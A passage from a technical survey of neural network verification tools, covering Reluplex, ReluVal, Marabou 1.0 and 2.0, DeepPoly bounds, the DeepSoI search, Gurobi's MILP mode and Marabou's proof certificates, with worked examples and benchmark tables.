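| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | holds on 41, timeout on 4 | 110 h | 1,522,384 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | holds on 1, violated on 35 | 23 h | 372,903 |
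| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds on all | 7.8 h | 52,080 |
| Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds on all | 3.5 h | 23,940 |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | holds | 5.4 h | 58,914 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": repeat it or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 h | 116,697 |

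Reluplex proved the other three requirements, each for a single network, in 5.5, 28 and 50 hours. In total, it answered 166 of 171 queries in about ten days of computing. The average search depth for each requirement was at most 69 nested splits, far fewer than the 300 ReLUs. The violation in the last row confirmed a disagreement with the original table that had also shown up in simulations. The 35 violations of the second requirement were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

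Katz and colleagues also encoded two copies of a network in one query to check whether any two nearby inputs, anywhere in the input space, could produce clearly different outputs. Reluplex can handle such a query without changes to the algorithm, but the query has twice as many ReLUs and a much larger input region, and they could settle it only for small networks.

These results were not guaranteed against rounding errors. A large network can need millions of pivots, and exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower than floating point, so Reluplex used floating point. Every 5,000 pivots, it measured the accumulated error and rebuilt the tableau if the error exceeded 0.000001. Even with these checks, Reluplex reported false counterexamples, which led Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) to leave two networks out of a comparison in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*.

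### Symbolic bounds and their origin in ReluVal

Wang and colleagues had built ReluVal, a verifier that uses no SMT or linear programming solver. For each neuron, it keeps two linear expressions in the network's inputs, one never above the neuron's value and one never below it. It builds these layer by layer, forward from the inputs, using the sign of each weight to choose between the previous layer's expressions, as in DeepPoly. At the end, it substitutes the input ranges into the expressions to get numerical bounds.

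At an unstable ReLU the expression no longer describes the output, because the output is zero for some inputs and follows the expression for others. ReluVal then does the following:

- The lower expression becomes 0.
- The upper expression stays if it is positive for every permitted input. Otherwise its largest value, a constant, replaces it.

In the first hidden layer the two expressions are identical, so an unstable neuron there always gets constant bounds. In the running example, the expression for a is x1 + x2, which ranges from −2 to 2, so p gets the bounds 0 and 2, as does q. This gives 0 ≤ s ≤ 4, the same as interval arithmetic, whereas DeepPoly's sloping upper lines give s ≤ 3. Neurify, presented in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), improved on ReluVal by combining symbolic intervals with a linear relaxation.

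The method gives much tighter bounds once the neurons are stable. Suppose a split on the inputs has left x1 in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [−0.5, 0.5]. Neither a nor b can now be negative, so s = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1, which lies in [1, 2]. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 3]. If a neuron in a further layer had the input s − 2.5, symbolic bounds would show that it is always inactive, while interval bounds would leave it unstable and the search might have to split on it.

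ReluVal creates such situations by cutting input ranges in half, starting with the input that most influences the output. It was faster than Reluplex on all ten requirements from the Reluplex paper, but by very different factors. On the requirement that took Reluplex the longest on a single network, Reluplex needed 220,331 seconds and ReluVal needed 47. On the requirement that most networks violate, where no bound can settle the query, Reluplex took 123,420 seconds and ReluVal took 117,243. Wang and colleagues report an average speedup of 200 times across all their tests, which included five new requirements.

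They also measured the effect of the symbolic expressions alone. Compared with plain intervals and the same kind of input splitting, the expressions halved the average depth of the search tree and cut the running time by 99.99%. In exchange for its speed, ReluVal handles a narrower range of queries. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* notes that ReluVal's inputs must form a box, with a separate range for each input.

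### What Marabou 1.0 added

Katz, Huang and colleagues (2019) presented Marabou as the successor to Reluplex in *The Marabou Framework for Verification and Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*. Marabou keeps Reluplex's cycle of pivots, repairs and late splits, and adds ReluVal's symbolic bounds as another way to deduce phases. The symbolic pass starts from the search's latest bounds and phases, and returns any tighter bounds to the search. For example, in a branch where both neurons of the small network are active, it derives s = 2x1 ≤ 2 directly, whatever rows the tableau currently contains.

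Combining the symbolic pass with simplex keeps the wider query language. The symbolic pass uses only the separate range of each input, but simplex still enforces any linear constraints between inputs. Marabou also handles piecewise-linear functions other than ReLU, the first of which was max-pooling. Adding a function only requires code that checks whether an assignment satisfies it, proposes repairs, lists its cases and derives bounds.

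Reluplex had delegated its linear algebra to GLPK, and translating data back and forth slowed it down, so the developers wrote a new simplex core for Marabou. They also added a divide-and-conquer mode. If a query exceeds its time limit, Marabou splits the input region and tries each part with a longer limit. The parts can run on separate processors, but the mode often saves time even on one processor because smaller regions give tighter bounds.

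The evaluation used 180 ACAS Xu queries, with a time limit of one hour each. Marabou ran in divide-and-conquer mode on four cores. It was generally faster than Planet, both on these queries and on 581 others, including Ehlers's 500 collision queries. It was generally slower than ReluVal, though faster on some queries. The gap narrowed with more cores. With 64 cores, Marabou was faster on average, and both tools finished every ACAS Xu query within two hours, except for a few on which ReluVal crashed.

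Marabou did less well in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019), where the unmodified verifier solved only 35 of 90 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of 20 hours each. On the queries that both versions solved, a version that first tried a smaller, approximate network had a median time of 1,045 seconds, compared with 63,671 seconds for the original.

### How much the network-wide bounds contributed

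Nobody has published a figure for how much of Marabou's gain over Reluplex came from symbolic bounds. The 2019 evaluation compared the two tools on the 180 ACAS Xu queries, but Marabou also had a new simplex core and a divide-and-conquer mode, and ran on four cores. The developers did not test these changes separately. ReluVal's figure of 99.99% does not measure this share, because it compares symbolic bounds with plain intervals, and Reluplex already used simplex and row-based tightening to make up for part of what intervals lose.

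Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020) came closest to a direct test in *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, which extended Marabou to networks whose neurons output only −1 or 1. They ran 500 robustness queries on a digit classifier, using eight cores and a limit of 5,000 seconds, and switched off one of the verifier's features at a time. The full version solved 458 queries. It solved 218 when it split the input ranges in half instead of splitting on neurons, and 436 without a step that merges consecutive linear layers.

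Switching off symbolic bounds slightly improved the overall result, so on average they slowed the solver down. They helped on some queries where the requirement held (UNSAT). The full version solved one more UNSAT query than the version without them and was faster on 21% of the instances. ReLU networks may well benefit more, because the neurons tested here jump between two values, which a linear expression approximates badly. The choice of what to split on mattered far more here than the symbolic bounds did.

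That choice also depends on the network. Halving input ranges suits ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but it suits a problem with 784 pixels poorly. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced a second way for Marabou to divide a query, by neuron phases. Some of the gain from divide-and-conquer comes from better bounds. In the small network above, ReluVal's rule gives no tighter bounds than intervals while both neurons are unstable, but it gives the exact answer once a smaller input region makes them stable.

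*Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) adapted this generation of Marabou to find optimal values, such as the smallest input change that produces a wrong output, and compared it with MIPVerify, which relies on a mixed-integer solver. Marabou solved 174 of 225 such problems on ACAS Xu, while MIPVerify solved 138. On digit classifiers, Marabou solved 14 of 200 and MIPVerify solved 61. Both tools also tightened bounds with a solver before the search, so the results do not isolate the effect of the symbolic method.

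Marabou's developers took its results against ReluVal as evidence that it needed more reasoning about the whole network, and later versions added DeepPoly.

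## Marabou 2.0 (2024): DeepPoly bounds at every search state

Version 2.0 changed both how Marabou bounds neurons and how it looks for solutions. It computes DeepPoly bounds for the whole network each time the search reaches a new state, that is, a new combination of bounds and fixed phases. A procedure called DeepSoI has replaced Reluplex's repairs as the default way to find a solution. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *Marabou 2.0*, describe how the parts fit together. At each state, the tool works through these steps:

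1. The network-level reasoner, a module that stores the network's layers and weights, takes the current bounds and runs DeepPoly.
2. The search adopts any tighter bounds. These may fix more phases, or they may contradict the query, in which case the state is UNSAT.
3. A linear solver looks for a solution to the linear relaxation. If there is none, the state is UNSAT.
4. If there is one, DeepSoI tries to turn it into a solution that also satisfies every ReLU. If it succeeds, the whole query is SAT.
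5. Otherwise Marabou splits on a neuron, which creates two new states.

The developer Omri Isac still presented the search as this kind of loop in a July 2026 tutorial (Isac, 2026, in *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*).

### Preparing the query

Before the search starts, a preprocessor repeatedly propagates bounds through all the constraints and removes ReLUs whose phase the bounds fix. The first Marabou also did this, but so slowly that it could become a bottleneck. Marabou 2.0 uses a better data structure that makes this step about 60 times as fast.

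Marabou then infers the network's layers from the equations and activation constraints, so users don't have to supply a single standard network. For example, to check whether a robot can get stuck in a loop, they can encode several copies of its controller, add equations for how the robot moves between steps, and require the last state to equal the first. Marabou treats the chain of copies as one long network and computes DeepPoly bounds for it. If it cannot infer a network from the constraints, it searches without the network-level reasoner.

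The search can split eight kinds of constraint into cases, including ReLU, maximum, absolute value, rounding and any "or" of linear constraints. Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid have no linear cases to split into, but Marabou can still bound them. For the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, it can also refine a linear approximation whenever the approximation produces a false counterexample.

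### Bounding the neurons

Suppose the search on the small network has reached a state in which x1 lies in [−1, 0] and x2 in [−1, 1]. Both a and b then lie in [−2, 1], so the upper edges of their triangles are p ≤ (a + 2)/3 and q ≤ (b + 2)/3. DeepPoly substitutes these back to the inputs:

s ≤ (a + 2)/3 + (b + 2)/3 = (2x1 + 4)/3 ≤ 4/3

Interval arithmetic and ReluVal's rule both give s ≤ 2, because they use the constant 1 as the upper bound of p and of q. If a neuron in a later layer had the input s − 1.5, only DeepPoly would show that it is inactive. DeepPoly's bound would close the state for the query s ≥ 1.5, but for s ≥ 1 the state stays open, with both neurons unstable.

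Tightening one neuron's bounds can loosen DeepPoly's bound on a later neuron. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou et al., 2026) points out this effect in CROWN, an equivalent method. It happens because the lower line of an unstable ReLU depends on its interval. Suppose the inputs keep their full range, but other constraints have narrowed b to [−2, 1.9]. The interval extends further below zero than above it, so DeepPoly uses q ≥ 0, and substitution back to the inputs gives an upper limit of 2 for the output p − q. If the lower end of the interval then rises to −1.8, the interval extends further above zero, so DeepPoly switches to q ≥ b, and the upper limit rises to 3. A verifier can avoid this loosening by keeping the older bound, which remains valid throughout that branch of the search.

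DeepPoly is one of seven analyses in the network-level reasoner:

| Analysis | How it works | Needs an external LP solver |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | passes ranges forward through the layers | no |
| Symbolic propagation | passes linear expressions in the inputs forward | no |
| DeepPoly/CROWN (default) | substitutes linear bounds back to the inputs | no |
| LP-based tightening | minimises and maximises a neuron over the linear relaxation | yes |
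| Forward-backward analysis | also passes the output constraints back through the layers | yes |
| MILP-based tightening | the same as LP-based, but with exact ReLUs | yes |
| Iterative propagation | looks for neurons with only one possible phase and uses them to find more | yes |

MILP stands for mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a neuron with input c in [l, u] and output d, it can express the ReLU exactly with a variable z that is either 0 or 1:

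d ≥ 0,  d ≥ c,  d ≤ u·z,  d ≤ c − l·(1 − z)

The inequalities force d = c when z = 1 and d = 0 when z = 0. Letting z take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle relaxation, so LP-based tightening is the same calculation without the requirement that z be a whole number. In the example state, LP-based tightening gives s ≤ 4/3, no better than DeepPoly. MILP-based tightening gives s ≤ 1, the true maximum, and so would refute a query such as s ≥ 1.2. However, finding an exact bound on the output is as hard as the verification problem itself.

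### Looking for an assignment: DeepSoI

The query s ≥ 1 is still undecided in the example state. The linear solver might return x1 = x2 = 0 with p = q = 0.5. This assignment satisfies the relaxation, but the real network would output zero for both neurons. If Reluplex repaired these ReLUs, the result could violate the relaxation again.

DeepSoI never leaves the relaxation. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, define an error for each ReLU, which for the neuron with input a and output p is:

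error = min(p − a, p)

The first term is zero when p is correct for the active phase, and the second is zero when p is correct for the inactive phase. Neither term can be negative inside the triangle. The "sum of infeasibilities" in the title is the sum of the errors over all ReLUs, and it is zero exactly when the assignment is a real counterexample.

A linear solver cannot minimise this sum directly because of the "min" in each error. Once the procedure has chosen one of the two terms for every neuron, though, the sum becomes an ordinary linear function. The example has four such choices:

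| Phases assumed | Sum to minimise | Smallest value in the relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| both active | (p − a) + (q − b) | 1 |
| a active, b inactive | (p − a) + q | 0 |
| a inactive, b active | p + (q − b) | 0 |
| both inactive | p + q | 1 |

DeepSoI starts from the phases that match the linear solver's solution. Here a and b are both zero, which counts as active, so the first minimum is 1. DeepSoI then picks a neuron at random, switches its term and minimises again. Switching b gives a minimum of 0 at x1 = 0, x2 = 1. The real network outputs s = 1 there, so the answer is SAT and no split is needed.

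With n unstable neurons there are 2^n choices, too many to try in most networks, and switching one neuron at a time can reach a choice from which every further switch makes the sum larger. DeepSoI therefore sometimes accepts a worse choice, using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard random sampling method. It always accepts a switch that lowers the minimum, and accepts one that raises it by Δ with probability exp(−β·Δ). In the experiments β was 10, so it accepted an increase of 0.1 about 37% of the time and an increase of 0.5 less than 1% of the time.

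Given unlimited time, this random search finds a counterexample with probability 1 if one exists, but with no guarantee of how soon. It could prove UNSAT only by trying every combination. The search therefore stops after a set number of rejected switches, two in most of the experiments, and Marabou then splits.

### Splitting and backtracking

DeepSoI also helps to decide which neuron to split on. Each time it proposes to switch a neuron, it records how much the minimum changes and updates the neuron's score, called its pseudo-impact:

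new score = γ·(old score) + (1 − γ)·|change in the minimum|

Scores start at zero, and γ was 0.5 in the experiments. In the example, switching b changed the minimum from 1 to 0, so b's score rises to 0.5. Marabou splits on the neuron with the highest score, because fixing its phase should bring the search closer to either a counterexample or a contradiction. Early scores are unreliable because they are based on few switches, so Marabou uses a fixed rule for roughly the first three levels of the tree. *Learning to Split* (2025) kept the fixed rule for the first three splits when comparing a learned splitting rule with Marabou's existing ones.

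Davis and colleagues spend more time on these early splits, since a bad choice near the root duplicates work in everything below it. Their method shortlists ten neurons, tries splits on each to a depth of two, and counts how many other phases the resulting bounds fix. A split that fixes m phases on one side and n on the other scores m·n/(m + n + 1), which favours balanced splits. Fixing five phases on each side scores 2.3, while fixing nine on one side and one on the other scores only 0.8. If a trial shows that a neuron has the same phase on both sides of a split, Marabou can fix that phase permanently. They tested the approach in Marabou and α,β-CROWN, where it solved up to 57% more instances.

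A search that visits thousands of states must also make and undo splits quickly. The obvious way to make a active is to add the equation p = a, but then the solver has to recompute its tableau from scratch. Marabou 2.0 instead adds an equation for every ReLU before the search begins:

p − a − g = 0, with g ≥ 0

The auxiliary variable g, which also appears in PICID's query format, is the gap between output and input. It lets the solver express each choice of phase as a change to a bound. A maximum, y = max(x1, x2), has two gaps, y − x1 and y − x2, and each case of the split sets one of them to zero.

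This makes the tableau larger. Isac's tutorial encodes a network with two inputs and three ReLUs as seven equations over twelve variables, of which three equations and three variables exist only for this purpose. But the equations stay the same throughout the search. Pivoting never changes their solutions, so after backtracking the solver can continue from its current tableau and only needs to restore the bounds. Wu and colleagues found that this cut the simplex engine's running time by over 50%. Memory use also fell, because Marabou no longer saves a copy of the tableau at each split.

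Version 2.0 did not learn conflict clauses, but its developers were working on it. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* later introduced a method for reusing conflict clauses from earlier queries. With this method, Marabou found the largest safe change within the time limit for 185 of 1,000 digit images, up from 160.

### How much faster version 2.0 is

The developers compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version that already had symbolic bounds. They ran 745 queries on one core with a one-hour limit per query and no external solver. The queries came from four applications: loops in robot navigation, traffic signs seen through haze, patterns of active neurons in ACAS Xu networks, and explanations of a digit classifier's decisions. Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Its median peak memory use was 57 megabytes,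 compared with 604 for the early version.

The gains varied widely between queries. For one robot controller, the early version timed out on all five queries, while version 2.0 proved each one UNSAT in 6 to 14 minutes. On some satisfiable queries the early version was much faster, for example 0.2 seconds against 25.5, probably because its repairs happened to reach a counterexample quickly. The comparison measures all the changes in version 2.0 together, so it does not show how much DeepPoly contributed.

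Wu and colleagues evaluated DeepSoI separately in a 2022 paper, using 990 queries on 11 networks. Some of the networks classified digits, traffic signs or small colour photographs, and others estimated an aircraft's position on a taxiway. Each query ran on one thread with a one-hour limit. All the Marabou configurations began with the same DeepPoly bounds and solved linear programs with Gurobi instead of Marabou's own simplex engine.

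| Method | Queries solved, of 990 |
|---|---|
| Marabou, solving only the relaxation at each state | 463 |
| The same search with DeepSoI | 711 |
| DeepSoI with pseudo-impact splitting | 730 |
| Gurobi on the mixed-integer encoding | 673 |
| ERAN, another verifier, using DeepPoly and Gurobi | 663 |

DeepSoI alone added 248 solved queries, and the new splitting rule added another 19. ERAN was ahead at time limits of up to about 30 seconds because DeepSoI spends longer at each state, which easy queries don't need. In a comparison of two-thread versions, Marabou's advantage over ERAN was mainly on satisfiable queries, and both tools solved most of the unsatisfiable ones efficiently.

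DeepSoI can find counterexamples that an attack program, which only searches for counterexamples, misses. Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a leading attack program, on 120 pairs of an image and a digit classifier to find the smallest change to the image that caused a misclassification. DeepSoI then found a smaller change in 53% of the cases, and these changes were 26% smaller on average.

### Tighter bounds against cheaper states

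Tighter bounds usually take longer to compute, so the tightest method is not always the fastest. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) compared interval, symbolic and DeepPoly bounds in a method that uses Marabou as its solver.

The method replaces the network with a smaller one whose output is never lower than the original's, so any upper bound proved for the smaller network also holds for the original. In one example, the input x is between 20 and 21, and two hidden neurons have values 10x and x. The output is 3·10x + 4·x = 34x, which is at most 714, and the query is whether it can exceed 800. Merging the hidden neurons gives a network that outputs 70x, which is between 1,400 and 1,470. The solver therefore returns a false counterexample, and the method would have to undo the merge.

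However, the bounds show that the smaller network's output is always at least 1,400 − 714 = 686 higher than the original's. Cohen and colleagues therefore raise the threshold by 686, to 1,486. The smaller network's output cannot reach 1,486, so the original query is UNSAT. Tighter bounds on the two outputs allow a larger increase and so rule out more false counterexamples.

They tried the three bounding methods on robustness queries for the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of two hours each:

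| Bounds used to raise the threshold | Finished | Timed out |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 397 | 463 |
| Symbolic | 851 | 49 |
| DeepPoly | 833 | 67 |

Intervals were too loose. With them, the method finished 397 queries, the same number as its older version, which does not change the threshold. (The interval results add up to only 860 queries, compared with 900 for the others, but the missing 40 could not make up the difference between intervals and the tighter bounds.) Symbolic bounds did slightly better than DeepPoly, although Cohen and colleagues describe DeepPoly as more precise. They attribute this to symbolic bounds needing less computation.

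That explanation is plausible but untested, because Cohen and colleagues do not report how long the bounding step took. The difference is only 18 queries out of 900, and they warn that small changes to a query can make an SMT solver search very differently. They also changed the bounds only outside the solver, where the method adjusts the threshold. The result therefore doesn't show that symbolic bounds would beat DeepPoly at every state of Marabou's search, where each state also requires solving linear programs.

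An experiment in the DeepSoI paper shows the tradeoff inside that search. With Marabou's own simplex engine and a fixed splitting order, Wu and colleagues varied how many rejected switches DeepSoI allows before it gives up. These are the averages for the unsatisfiable queries that every setting solved:

| Rejected switches allowed | Search states | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,948 | 97.8 |
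| 2 | 12,712 | 129.0 |
| 3 | 6,122 | 83.6 |
| 4 | 5,586 | 108.1 |
| 5 | 6,404 | 137.0 |
| 6 | 8,948 | 187.8 |

Allowing three rejected switches instead of one halved the number of search states, but each state took about 80% longer, so the total time fell by only 14%. Allowing four gave the smallest search tree but took longer than allowing one. DeepSoI was not going to find counterexamples to these queries, so the reduction in states must have another cause. Wu and colleagues attribute it to bounds that the simplex engine derives while solving the extra linear programs, and infer that simplex finds some bounds that DeepPoly misses.

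Marabou's developers have since tried computing tighter bounds than DeepPoly's for only a few neurons. DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation treat each ReLU separately, which loses some of the relations between them. In the example state, they allow s = p + q to reach 4/3, although the real limit is 1. The inequality p + q ≤ 1 would enforce that limit, but finding such inequalities for every group of neurons takes too long in a large network. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them only for neurons that a splitting rule marks as important. On robustness queries for digit classifiers, this version solved 49% more queries than standard Marabou and reduced running time by 17%.

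### Handing the problem to Gurobi

Marabou also has an optional MILP mode, in which Gurobi does the search. Marabou preprocesses the query, tightens the bounds, writes every ReLU in the mixed-integer form given above and passes the whole problem to Gurobi. Tight bounds matter as much here as in Marabou's own search, because l and u appear in the inequalities and determine how loose the problem is before Gurobi fixes any z.

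In the 2022 experiments, this approach solved 673 queries, compared with 463 for Marabou's search without DeepSoI. Both used DeepPoly bounds and Gurobi's linear solver, so the difference came from how Gurobi organises its search. With DeepSoI, Marabou solved more queries than Gurobi overall, but not on every network. Gurobi solved 77 of 90 queries on the smallest digit classifier and DeepSoI 70, while on one of the taxiway networks DeepSoI solved 71 and Gurobi 40. Marabou's developers cite such differences as the reason for offering the Gurobi mode. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) reports that Marabou's entry that year ran Gurobi on the full problem on some processor cores, while the others ran a new search procedure that was still awaiting publication, presumably DeepSoI.

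The success of this mode suggests that much of Marabou's speed comes from its bounds and search strategy, and that its simplex engine could be replaced where only speed matters. Ehlers's experiment gave similar evidence, since Gurobi slightly outperformed Planet in most cases when given Planet's linear constraints. Marabou can use Gurobi as the linear solver inside DeepSoI, and its developers say Gurobi can be more efficient than their own engine. The built-in engine, however, needs no commercial licence. In the experiment with rejected switches, it also carried bounds over from one linear program to the next, which Wu and colleagues thought would be highly beneficial in a solver like Gurobi.

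Marabou's results also depend on Gurobi being correct. In the 2023 competition, Marabou used DeepPoly and then Gurobi on a set of vision transformers, whose layers multiply variables together and so cannot be split into linear cases. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports that Gurobi could return "infeasible" for such a problem when a counterexample was expected, which would make Marabou return a false UNSAT. The team behind α,β-CROWN, a rival verifier, discovered the fault. Marabou's proof module would not have caught it, because the module records only the steps of Marabou's own solver and Gurobi was doing the search.

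## Marabou's proof certificates: recording why every bound holds

When Marabou returns UNSAT, it can also write a proof for a separate, much simpler program to check. The proof covers the case splits, the contradiction at the end of each branch, and the tightened bounds that led to it. Isac, Barrett and colleagues introduced the method in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). They knew of no earlier verifier that could prove its UNSAT answers.

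### One vector for each contradiction

A branch of the search ends when its linear constraints alone have no solution. To prove this, Marabou uses a variant of the Farkas lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities. For equations A·x = 0 and bounds l ≤ x ≤ u, exactly one of these holds:

- Some x satisfies the equations and the bounds.
- There is a vector w, with one number per equation, such that wᵀ·A·x is negative for every x within the bounds.

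The second case rules out a solution, because any solution would make wᵀ·A·x equal to zero. To check w, a program multiplies each equation by its entry in w and adds the results. It then finds the largest value the sum can take, as Reluplex does for a tableau row, using upper bounds for variables with positive coefficients and lower bounds for those with negative ones. The proof is valid if this value is below zero.

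Take the query s ≥ 2.5 on the small network, in the leaf where both neurons are active. With g and h as the gaps between output and input, the equations are:

1. x1 + x2 − a = 0
2. x1 − x2 − b = 0
3. p + q − s = 0
4. p − a − g = 0
5. q − b − h = 0

The active phases set the upper bounds of g and h to zero. The vector w = (1, 1, 1, −1, −1) combines the equations into

2·x1 + g + h − s = 0

but the left side is at most 2·1 + 0 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5. These five numbers prove that the leaf has no solution.

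Simplex finds w as a by-product. Every row of its tableau is a combination of the original equations, so when a row reveals a contradiction, the multipliers that produce that row form w. The solver adds an extra variable to each equation at the start, and can then read the multipliers from the coefficients of these variables in that row.

### A vector for each bound

A solver may tighten bounds many thousands of times, often using one new bound to derive the next. Storing a proof of every step would take too much memory, and many steps never contribute to a contradiction. Isac and colleagues instead keep two vectors per variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. Each vector records how to derive the bound directly from bounds supplied by the query, case splits or ReLU rules. With n variables and m equations, the vectors take space proportional to n·m, however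 many times the solver tightens a bound.

All vectors start at zero. When a row x = Σ cⱼ·yⱼ gives x a tighter upper bound, its new vector is:

Σ cⱼ·(upper-bound vector of yⱼ) (over cⱼ > 0) + Σ cⱼ·(lower-bound vector of yⱼ) (over cⱼ < 0) + the row's own multipliers

The rule for lower bounds swaps "upper" and "lower". Suppose that in the both-active leaf the solver starts with bounds on the inputs, the gaps and s, and works forward:

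| New bound | Row used | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ 2 | a = x1 + x2 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| b ≤ 2 | b = x1 − x2 | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| p ≤ 2 | p = a + g | (1, 0, 0, −1, 0) |
| q ≤ 2 | q = b + h | (0, 1, 0, 0, −1) |
| s ≤ 4 | s = p + q | (1, 1, 1, −1, −1) |

The last vector is the w found above. The solver has recorded only s ≤ 4, which does not contradict s ≥ 2.5, but the vector proves s ≤ 2 because x2 cancels when the equations are added. A vector always proves the recorded bound and sometimes proves a tighter one.

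When a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, subtracting the lower bound's vector from the upper bound's gives a w for the contradiction.

### Lemmas for ReLUs and the proof tree

Adding equations cannot carry a bound across a ReLU, because the ReLU is not one of the equations. Marabou records such a step as a lemma, which consists of the bound it started from, the vector that proves that bound, the rule it applied and the resulting bound. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, list the eight rules. For a ReLU with input a, output p and gap g = p − a, they are:

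| If | then |
|---|---|
| p ≤ t | a ≤ t |
| a ≤ t, with t ≥ 0 | p ≤ t |
| a ≥ 0 | g ≤ 0 |
| p ≥ t, with t > 0 | g ≤ 0 |
| g ≥ t, with t > 0 | p ≤ 0 |
| g ≤ t | a ≥ −t |
| a ≥ t, with t ≤ 0 | g ≤ −t |
| p ≥ t, with t < 0 | p ≥ 0 |

Four lemmas are enough to prove that s ≥ 2.5 is UNSAT without a split. Equation 2 gives b ≤ 2, so q ≤ 2 by the second rule. Equation 3 then gives p ≥ 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so g ≤ 0 by the fourth rule. The same two steps with the neurons swapped give p ≤ 2 and h ≤ 0. The vector w = (1, 1, 1, −1, −1) then completes the proof.

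If Marabou splits instead, the proof is a tree with three leaves, which also use p ≤ 2 and q ≤ 2:

- *a inactive:* the vector (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) gives p + q − s, which is at most 0 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.5.
- *a active, b inactive:* the same vector gives at most 2 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5.
- *Both active:* the vector (1, 1, 1, −1, −1) gives at most −0.5.

A lemma holds at the node where Marabou learned it and at every node below. The checker first confirms that the root matches the query. It then goes through the tree, checking that each pair of branches covers both phases of a ReLU, that each lemma follows a permitted rule, and that each leaf's vector yields a negative number. It never has to choose a split, pivot a tableau or divide. PICID, which learns its conflict clauses from such vectors, writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard SMT format. NeuralSAT's checker solves the leaves again.

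A tree can still be exponentially large. Isac and colleagues point out that a way to produce short proofs for all UNSAT queries would show that NP = coNP, a major open question in complexity theory.

### The 2022 evaluation

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 ACAS Xu queries, four for each network. Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of them. The proofs for these queries had more than 1.46 million leaves, and the checker rejected 77 leaves. The rejected leaves came from 16 queries, so the other 97 proofs passed. Most of the 16 had only a few rejected leaves, but one had many, possibly because of very small coefficients in its equations.

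A rejected leaf means that the vector is wrong, but the UNSAT answer may still be right. Isac and colleagues gave all 77 rejected leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, and it confirmed each one as UNSAT in under 20 seconds. They suggest routinely using the numerical verifier for most of the search and a precise solver for the leaves that fail. If the precise solver also produces proofs, its proof can replace the faulty vector.

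Producing proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking a proof took 66.5% less time than solving the query. The 5.7% does not include the slowdown from switching off features that cannot produce proofs, because Isac and colleagues switched them off in all the experiments. Marabou's preprocessing stayed on but ran before proof production began, so the proofs rely on its results without verifying them.

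### A checker with its own proof

The 2022 checker is a C++ program, and rounding errors or bugs could make it accept an invalid proof. Desmartin and colleagues therefore rewrote it in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. Imandra computes with exact numbers and can prove theorems about the code it runs.

They restated the Farkas lemma in terms of linear expressions, which was easier to prove formally. Some of these expressions must equal zero and others must be at least zero. If multiples of the first kind and non-negative multiples of the second kind add up to a negative constant, the constraints have no solution. For the both-active leaf, the combined equation and the bounds give:

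(2·x1 + g + h − s) + 2·(1 − x1) + (0 − g) + (0 − h) + (s − 2.5) = −0.5

The first bracket must be zero and the others cannot be negative, so the sum cannot be −0.5. Desmartin and colleagues showed by hand that every valid vector from Marabou converts into this form. They used Imandra to prove the direction of the lemma that the checker relies on. They also used it to prove that the two branches of a ReLU split cover every solution and that all eight ReLU rules are sound.

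The 2024 version left the theorem about the whole checker to future work. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) report a full proof of certificate correctness.

The verified checker is much slower. On 90 UNSAT queries about a robot controller, both checkers accepted every proof, but the C++ version took about 0.05 seconds on average and the Imandra version about 106 seconds. Exact arithmetic explains part of the difference. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of it to data structures chosen to make the code easier to verify, so a faster version may be possible.

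### Removing what the proof does not need

Marabou stores lemmas as it learns them, before it can determine which ones the proof will use. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents three algorithms that remove unnecessary lemmas while the search is still running.

The first, dependency analysis, works backwards from each leaf. In the both-active leaf, the check uses the upper bounds of x1, g and h and the lower bound of s. The proof needs any lemmas that produced these bounds, and the algorithm then examines their vectors in the same way. In the proof without splits, it keeps the four lemmas listed above. If Marabou had also learned a ≥ 0 from g ≤ 0, nothing would depend on that lemma, so the algorithm would delete it.

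The second algorithm also uses the margin by which a contradiction holds. In one example, a leaf's expression is at most −2, and a lemma has lowered one variable's upper bound from 1 to 0. Restoring the old bound raises the maximum to −1, which is still negative, so the proof doesn't need the lemma. The algorithm starts by removing the lemmas that contribute least, which leaves the fewest possible for that vector. In the small network the margin is only 0.5, and the upper bound of g would be 4 without its lemma, so the lemma has to stay.

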